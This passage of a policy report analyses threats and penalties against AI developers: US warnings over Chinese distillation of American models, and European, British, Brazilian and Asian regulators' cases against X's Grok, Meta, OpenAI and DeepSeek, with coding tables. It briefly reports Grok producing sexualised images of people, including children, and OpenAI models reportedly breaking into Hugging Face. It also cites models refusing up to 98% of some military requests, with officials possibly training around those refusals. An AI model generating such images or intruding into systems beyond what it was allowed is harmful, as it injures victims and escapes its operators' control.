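Washington was therefore willing to act during the truce, but it acted over chip access and against companies outside mainland China, where the political risk was probably lower. The legal case was also more familiar, because diverting controlled chips breaks existing export rules, whereas the law on distillation is unsettled. A mainland developer accused only of distillation has less to fear from the November listings than their timing might suggest.

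### Whether developers changed course

The July threat seems to have had little effect on distillation, though nobody can measure it directly. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspected exchanges, compared with more than 16 million it attributed to three Chinese developers in February. The figures may cover different companies and periods, some of the traffic may predate the threat, and better detection would also raise the count. But nothing in the figures suggests that developers had stopped.

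The clearest change since July is a slowdown in Chinese model releases. Z.AI (Zhipu) had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The model has roughly three trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, according to the Business Times, which carried the report. One of the people said the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new computing rule could push the release into 2027.

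Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the gap between its major releases from the usual six months to twelve months or more.

Neither company's sources gave the threat of sanctions as a reason. Z.AI had already been on the Entity List since January 2025, so a threat to list it could not have changed its plans. If the source is right that safeguards delayed GLM-5.5, Z.AI was still relying on answers from American models well after Washington had called the practice a national security threat.

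The reports warrant some caution because their sources are anonymous, and a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame Washington or its rivals. A model of three trillion parameters could also run late for ordinary engineering reasons. Z.AI partly worked around the delay by releasing GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model of 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let the model match others several times larger.

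A safeguard can slow a developer that has no intention of complying, which a threat can't do. It can also make a later threat more effective, because the developer has less to lose by giving up distillation. In the worked example, the developer complies only if doing so cuts its chance of a listing by more than 30 percentage points. Suppose that the November rule has already halved the harm a listing could do, from 20 to 10. The requirement then rises to 60 points:

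$$\frac{6}{20} = 30\%, \qquad \frac{6}{10} = 60\%, \qquad \frac{3}{10} = 30\%.$$

If safeguards then halve the value of distilling, from 6 to 3, the requirement falls back to 30 points. The numbers are invented, but the two November pressures have opposite effects on the threat, and an official who wants a listing to influence developers should consider both.

The value of distillation may be much higher than in that example. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, told Johnson that foreign developers could stay six to twelve months behind American ones for 5 to 10% of the spending. If so, doing the same work without distillation would cost ten to twenty times as much, and few penalties would outweigh the savings. Harrigan was arguing for a law, and his estimate is hard to reconcile with how much Chinese developers are spending on rented chips. Still, a developer may expect to lose more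 by complying than by accepting a listing.

### What complying would have involved

Washington fairly clearly wanted developers to stop using fraudulent accounts to copy closed American models on a huge scale. It was much less clear what other copying Washington objected to, though by Axios's account the policy permitted both authorised and small-scale distillation.

The House bill would have set a rule that was hard to follow. Its definition of a model extraction attack includes using a model's answers to train another model in breach of the owner's terms. Maldonado objects that these terms are private contracts, which differ between companies and change often. A developer could therefore break federal law because an American company had changed its terms.

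The bill excludes training that the model's owner permits, but many Chinese developers cannot use this exclusion because owners such as Anthropic do not offer their models in China. To comply, these developers would have to avoid using those models for training at all, a requirement that is simple to understand, even if it is expensive to meet.

Proving compliance would be harder. Under the bill, officials could infer a developer's purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, from coordinated accounts, or from a match between the queries and another model's development timeline. These are sensible clues, but a developer that had stopped could still fall under suspicion if someone else's traffic surged shortly before it released a good model.

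Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each company it names, mainly as a matter of due process. That would also make the threat work better, because a company that knew which accounts and months had led to the accusation could answer it or change its conduct, instead of having to guess what would satisfy officials.

The bill's timing provisions would give a company that stops its attacks some protection against being listed for past conduct. The listing decision applies to attacks after the first assessment, and the public list covers attacks in the past year. Blocking sanctions could still reach earlier conduct. Washington offered Moonshot no such assurance in July, and no official publicly promised that a company that stopped would escape punishment.

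### Objections to the threats

Critics of the threats argue that they protect American companies from cheaper competitors. The House bill lends some support to that argument, because American companies would decide through their terms of service which uses of their products could lead to federal sanctions, and would supply much of the evidence. Axios noted that American businesses were increasingly choosing Chinese models because of their price, so those businesses would lose a cheaper option if Washington drove the models away.

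The companies asking for protection also face lawsuits over their own training, and Johnson notes that media organisations, artists and other creators accuse American AI companies of using their work without permission or payment. These accusations weaken the moral complaint against distillation more than the practical one, because creating false accounts is fraud regardless of who owns the answers. They also help to explain why Maldonado supports the bill but wants Congress to aim it at fraud combined with systematic extraction.

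Maldonado also sees a problem with the government's own conduct. The Pentagon wants models without usage rules that limit lawful military work, and recent research found that commercial models refuse up to 98% of some kinds of military requests, so officials might want to train around those refusals. Maldonado considers this quite different from fraud if the models are lawfully bought, but wants Congress to write the distinction into the bill because foreign developers could otherwise accuse Washington of doing what it punishes.

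Both sides also appeal to safety. Hansen and other supporters of a harder line argue that slowing Chinese developers gives American ones time to make their systems safer. Representative George Whitesides, who co-sponsored the October bill, argued that each month gained could go into safeguards. Maldonado adds that a distilled model may copy a frontier system's abilities without its safety guardrails.

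Critics reply that threats make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. If Moonshot were listed, an American lab would need a licence to send it controlled technology, which could include unpublished technical work on safeguards but not published research. The accusation alone could also damage trust, since a Chinese lab has less reason to discuss its weaknesses with people who may use them to justify sanctions.

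The safety case for the threats depends on whether they slow developers down. So far, the reported delays have come from American companies' safeguards and the computing rule, neither of which requires Washington to threaten a named developer. Those measures are easier to defend on safety grounds than a warning that may reduce trust somewhat without changing what developers do.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot on the coding sheet

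The coding sheet treats the two cases separately because officials accused the companies of different things. DeepSeek's case is harder to code because Washington never publicly told it to do anything. The entry below treats the threat as public from the June report, but a strict coder would leave DeepSeek out because that report relied on a leak rather than a message from Washington.

| Variable | DeepSeek, June 2026 | Moonshot, July 2026 |
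|---|---|---|
| Demand | Ambiguous: officials alleged military support but set no conditions | Ambiguous: stop covert, industrial-scale distillation, with no threshold or way to show compliance |
| Expected cost to target | Minor: Z.AI kept working after its 2025 listing, though H200 sales have since raised the stakes; Beijing would probably help | Major: Treasury sanctions would also threaten payments and foreign customers; Beijing's help is less certain |
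| Expected cost to sender | Major: the approval covered more than a hundred companies and Beijing could retaliate | Major: Beijing could retaliate, and American companies use Kimi models |
| Strength of commitment | Weak: the administration chose not to publish its own committee's decision | Weak: penalties were only "on the table" |
| Carried out by the end of November | No | No |
| Outcome | Unknown | Unknown |

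The costs are the most debatable entries. A coder who thought Beijing would not respond to a single listing might call the cost of punishing Moonshot minor, which would make Washington's inaction look more like indifference than fear. The cost to DeepSeek could also be major if the company had been planning to buy many H200s.

The November measures don't change the row on whether Washington carried out its threats, because the computing rule covers Chinese companies as a class and Commerce listed Apex and the Megaspeed companies over chip diversion. If officials issue no further warnings, DeepSeek's case would close in June 2027 under the one-year rule, and Moonshot's in July. If BIS lists Moonshot for distillation before then, Bessent's post will count as a threat carried out late.

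## Regulators' threats to block or fine foreign AI services

Since 2023, data protection and online safety regulators have used access to their countries' users as leverage over foreign AI services. Their cases are easier to follow than the American ones because the regulator usually publishes a demand with a date and the company usually has to answer.

Some regulators can also penalise a company before they finish investigating, by ordering it to stop using people's data. They can lift the order once the company has changed its conduct. Any fine comes later, sometimes by years. In bargaining models, a temporary order is a good way to change behaviour because lifting it gives the company back nearly everything it lost. A fine for past conduct is a poor way because the company can no longer avoid it by complying.

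### Training on users' posts: Ireland and Brazil

In July 2024, users of the social network X noticed a setting, on by default, that let X use their posts to train Grok, the chatbot of xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. X had been using Europeans' public posts since 7 May without first giving all of them a way to object. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is X's main supervisor under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation because X runs its European business from Dublin.

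In early August the commission asked the Irish High Court to suspend the practice, using an urgent power for the first time. X called the request unwarranted, but on 8 August, before any penalty had been imposed, it agreed in court to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September it made that commitment permanent, and the commission dropped the case.

X's promise covered only one batch of posts, and xAI released its next model, Grok-2, on 13 August. Nobody outside the company could check whether Grok-2 had been trained on the disputed posts. Settling the court case did not stop the commission from opening a full inquiry in April 2025 into the use of European posts to train Grok. The inquiry could end in a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

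Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its Brazilian privacy policy on 26 June 2024 so that it could train generative AI on users' public posts. On 2 July Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended that part of the policy and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about \$9,000) for each day Meta disobeyed. The ANPD objected that Meta had told users too little, made it hard for them to refuse, and included children's data.

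Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, but the agency gave it only a few more days to prove compliance. In mid-July Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil while the two sides talked. On 30 August the ANPD accepted a plan under which Meta would notify users, simplify the objection form and exclude under-18s' accounts. Meta could then start training.

The daily fine can't explain much of this, because a full year of it would have cost about \$3 million, roughly ten minutes of Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta probably worried more about what might follow, since Brazilian courts had blocked its WhatsApp service several times in 2015 and 2016. It could also fall back on what it had done in Europe, where it paused a similar plan in June at the Irish commission's request.

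The Irish and Brazilian regulators each asked for changes that did little harm to the company involved, such as a pause, a clearer notice or a way to refuse, and neither company needed one country's posts to build a good model. Stopping distillation would hurt a Chinese developer far more. Irish and Brazilian officials could also question a local subsidiary, which American officials can't do with Moonshot.

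### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data immediately. Ten days earlier a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also found no legal basis for training on personal data and no check on users' ages. It gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done in response or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. OpenAI cut off Italian users the next day.

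The Garante published its detailed conditions on 12 April, after the penalty. Most were due by 30 April, and OpenAI met enough of them to return on 28 April. It explained more fully how it trained on personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to this use, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. On 25 April it had also given users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training. The Garante allowed it more time to build a proper age check.

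OpenAI changed its service only after it was blocked from a market, but it had received no earlier warning it could have acted on. The block lasted four weeks. OpenAI did not have the full list of conditions for lifting it until nearly two weeks in, and the block ended sixteen days after that.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data, including the failings behind the original block. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. Other developers could conclude that complying restores access but doesn't prevent a fine. With so little assurance that complying will end the penalties, a developer has reason to comply only if it expects a block to cost more than it would have to pay later.

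### DeepSeek's answers to Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in late January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they trained on it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the answer wholly insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data at once.

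DeepSeek's refusal is the clearest among these cases because the company rejected the authority of the Italian regulator, the Garante, as well as its demand. DeepSeek had little to lose, since its app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, its website still worked for at least some Italians, and it had no Italian office for the Garante to pursue.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent similar questions within days and got a different response. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads on 15 February at the commission's suggestion. Existing users could keep using the app.

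In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data abroad without consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to a subsidiary of the Chinese company ByteDance. By then DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts. It also rewrote its privacy policy for Korea and let users opt out of having their data used for training. Downloads resumed on 28 April, just over ten weeks after the pause began, and the commission issued recommendations instead of a fine.

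The Korean commission had proposed a pause that DeepSeek could accept without conceding much, whereas the Garante issued its order two days after first writing to the company. DeepSeek may also have learned from its experience in Italy, or cared more about its Korean users. It did cooperate with another Italian regulator. In June 2025 the competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. DeepSeek negotiated and promised clearer warnings, and the authority closed the case in January 2026 without a fine.

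Neither country's action prevented people from running R1, because DeepSeek had published its weights on 20 January 2025. An open-weight model can therefore remain influential in a country where its developer has lost access to users.

### Grok's images in Britain and South-East Asia

Around the new year of 2026, X users found that Grok would undress people, including children, in photographs on request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Several governments acted within days of one another, so the order of events matters.

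| Date in 2026 | What governments did | What X did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline | |
| 9 January | | Replies to Ofcom and limits Grok's image tools on X to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14–15 January | | Announces measures to stop the Grok account creating intimate images of people |
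| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block, with conditions | |

X made the main change within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, before Britain or the EU had imposed anything. By then, though, Indonesia and Malaysia had already penalized X by blocking Grok. Politis' *'X' Rated* lists these bans alongside investigations in France, Germany and Australia. The Malaysian regulator blocked Grok after deciding that X's replies to its earlier notices relied too heavily on users reporting bad images. Both countries restored the service after the change.

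The British threat was bigger. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and ask a court to make internet providers block the service (Ofcom, 2026). Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). Ofcom was cautious about blocking, which it called a significant intervention because it affects people's access to information. It also reminded platforms that they could protect people in Britain without changing what users elsewhere see. A regulator can therefore get what it asks for while the model stays the same in the rest of the world.

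A smaller exchange later in the year is better evidence of how a threat and a promise work together, because X knew what to fix and benefited from complying. Ofcom found that some accounts with no proof of age could reach pornography on X and told the company, which fixed the fault immediately. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, the regulator then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, making no findings but keeping the right to return to it.

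The main part of the case, on illegal content, was still open, and Ofcom had not issued the provisional decision required before any fine. X's January measures had also proved incomplete. Grok still made sexualised images when prompted, even when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to Reuters findings repeated in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law also restricts what Ofcom can do about chatbots that are not part of a social network.

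### Ofcom's unpaid fines

By October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth more than £7 million on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Most of the 11 are small services based abroad, and some have deliberately set up in places where it is hard to find out who owns them.

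Ofcom expects larger firms to pay because they usually have British assets that bailiffs can seize. That is plausible for X, but the reasoning would apply much less to a Chinese developer with a website and no British office. Such a developer can also see Ofcom's enforcement record.

Ofcom can't ask a court to block a service just because its owner has not paid a fine, or once the breach has ended. A company that blocks British users or fixes the fault is therefore safe from a court-ordered block. Griffiths wants Parliament to relax both rules and make urgent orders easier to get. This would help with services that stop and start again, but it would also remove the automatic assurance that a company that ends its breach will keep its access. Ofcom would have to find another way to make that assurance credible.

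### The EU's slower case against X

The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Earlier in January, it had ordered X to preserve documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X*. The central issue is whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X should have sent a report before launching features that critically changed those risks.

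Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse images a low risk. Whether X had to include Grok depends on whether the chatbot counts as part of the platform or as a related system. Vergnolle argues it must be one or the other, and wants the Commission to say so plainly, because otherwise platforms can choose what to leave out.

The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026. X made its changes in mid-January, before the Commission opened the case, so the investigation can't have caused them, though X may have anticipated it.

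In the Commission's other case against X, the company changed its conduct after a penalty. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, about two years after it started investigating. On 15 July 2026 it accepted X's proposals for fixing the breaches, as Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported. If the Grok case moves at the same pace, a decision would come in early 2028, when today's version of Grok will be long out of date.

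### The AI Act's powers over model providers

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission more direct power over developers. It covers "general-purpose" models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. Providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training material and follow a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them.

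The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

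Nothing public indicates that the Commission has fined a provider or restricted a model under these powers, or named a developer it intends to punish. But its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests carry a small threat themselves, because a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

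The AI Office doesn't look ready for many cases at once. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, urged the office to use its powers more actively. He complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

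The EU gave companies a year's notice before enforcing its AI rules, so they faced a real threat during that time. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which offered an easier way to show compliance. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Many signatories were probably already doing much of what the code required, so their signatures are modest evidence that the threat changed their behavior.

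The Act gives regulators less leverage over open-weight models. It exempts their developers from some of the paperwork unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Delays to other parts of the Act are weak evidence about these powers. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. But the same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on schedule on 2 December 2026.

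That ban also covers general chatbots that lack adequate safeguards (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*), so it could apply to Grok. National authorities have to enforce it, and they are unevenly prepared. The week before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*).

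The Commission is also asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Like a Treasury threat aimed at banks, this pressure works through companies that have more to lose than the apps' developers.

### American threats against European rules

Washington has also made threats to get European rules relaxed. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. After the European Commission fined X that December, the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face restrictions in return, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four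 campaigners from entering the United States. The US government has since said it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

These threats have not stopped the Commission from acting against American companies. It opened the Grok case a month after the visa bans. *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) noted that this risked more criticism from the White House. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act over scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta could face a fine of up to 6% of its turnover.

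It is harder to tell whether American pressure has delayed the Grok decision or will shrink any fine. Vergnolle sees the case as a test because the images are so plainly illegal, and doubts that the Commission could enforce anything more contested if it fails here. The ten months without a decision could reflect fear of Washington or the Commission's ordinary slowness. In the worked example from the bargaining models, when penalties do more harm to the sender, more companies hold out, long before the harm is enough to stop the sender from imposing penalties. American pressure may likewise affect what developers do even if the Commission never drops a case.

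Chinese companies can't count on that kind of help from Washington. *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress* (Chávarri, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform AliExpress €550 million for failing to control the sale of unsafe and illegal goods, after penalizing its rival Temu. But AliExpress sells to Europeans on a large scale, and a developer that mostly publishes model weights has far less in Europe to seize. The EU can therefore collect fines most easily from American companies, whose government objects most loudly.

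### Other pressures and missing cases

Regulators were rarely the only people pressing a developer to change. In the week X restricted Grok, American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, Britain's government promised to bring a new criminal offence into force, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. X might have acted just as quickly without pressure from Ofcom. OpenAI also faced pressure from beyond Italy to settle with the Italian regulator, because other European regulators were considering whether to follow.

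Well-known cases aren't a random sample of regulators' threats. In June 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had received too little information. Google launched it a month later with more privacy controls. Few people would count that as a successful threat, so some successes are overlooked. Failures are overlooked too, since hardly anyone reports on a small foreign service that ignores a regulator's letter.

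Small demands also make regulators' threats look more effective than they are. In six of the eight cases below, the developer made at least some concessions, compared with at most 56% in TIES. But developers mostly changed notices, settings, filters and the data they collected afterward. X gave up a batch of training data, but no regulator here is known to have made a developer retrain a model or permanently abandon a release.

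### The cases on the coding sheet

In this sheet, a penalty means a fine or an imposed loss of users. Brazil's suspension of Meta's policy therefore counts as part of the demand, and the daily fine is the threat. South Korea's pause does not count as a penalty because it was agreed. Italy gave OpenAI no warning before its order, so the strength of Italy's commitment is not rated.

| Case | Demand | Cost to target | Cost to sender | Commitment | Carried out | Outcome |
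|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland and X, 2024 | Clear | Minor | Minor | Strong | No | Target yields partly, before imposition |
| Brazil and Meta, 2024 | Clear | Minor | Minor | Strong | No | Negotiated settlement, before imposition |
| Italy and OpenAI, 2023 | Ambiguous until 12 April | Major | Minor | None announced | Yes | Target yields partly, after imposition |
| Italy and DeepSeek, 2025 | Clear | Minor | Minor | Weak | Yes | Stalemate with the Garante |
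| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Clear | Minor | Minor | Moderate | No | Target yields largely, before imposition |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | Clear | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Yes | Target yields partly, after imposition |
| Britain and Grok, 2026 | Clear | Major | Major | Moderate | No | Target yields partly, before imposition; case open |
| EU and Grok, 2026 | Ambiguous | Major | Major | Moderate | No | Unknown; case open |

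The cost ratings for OpenAI and Grok are the easiest to dispute. Losing Italy alone would have been minor for OpenAI, so its rating is based on the assumption that other European regulators might have followed. The two "major" ratings for the sender's cost in the Grok cases are based on the assumption that Washington would retaliate for a heavy fine or a block.
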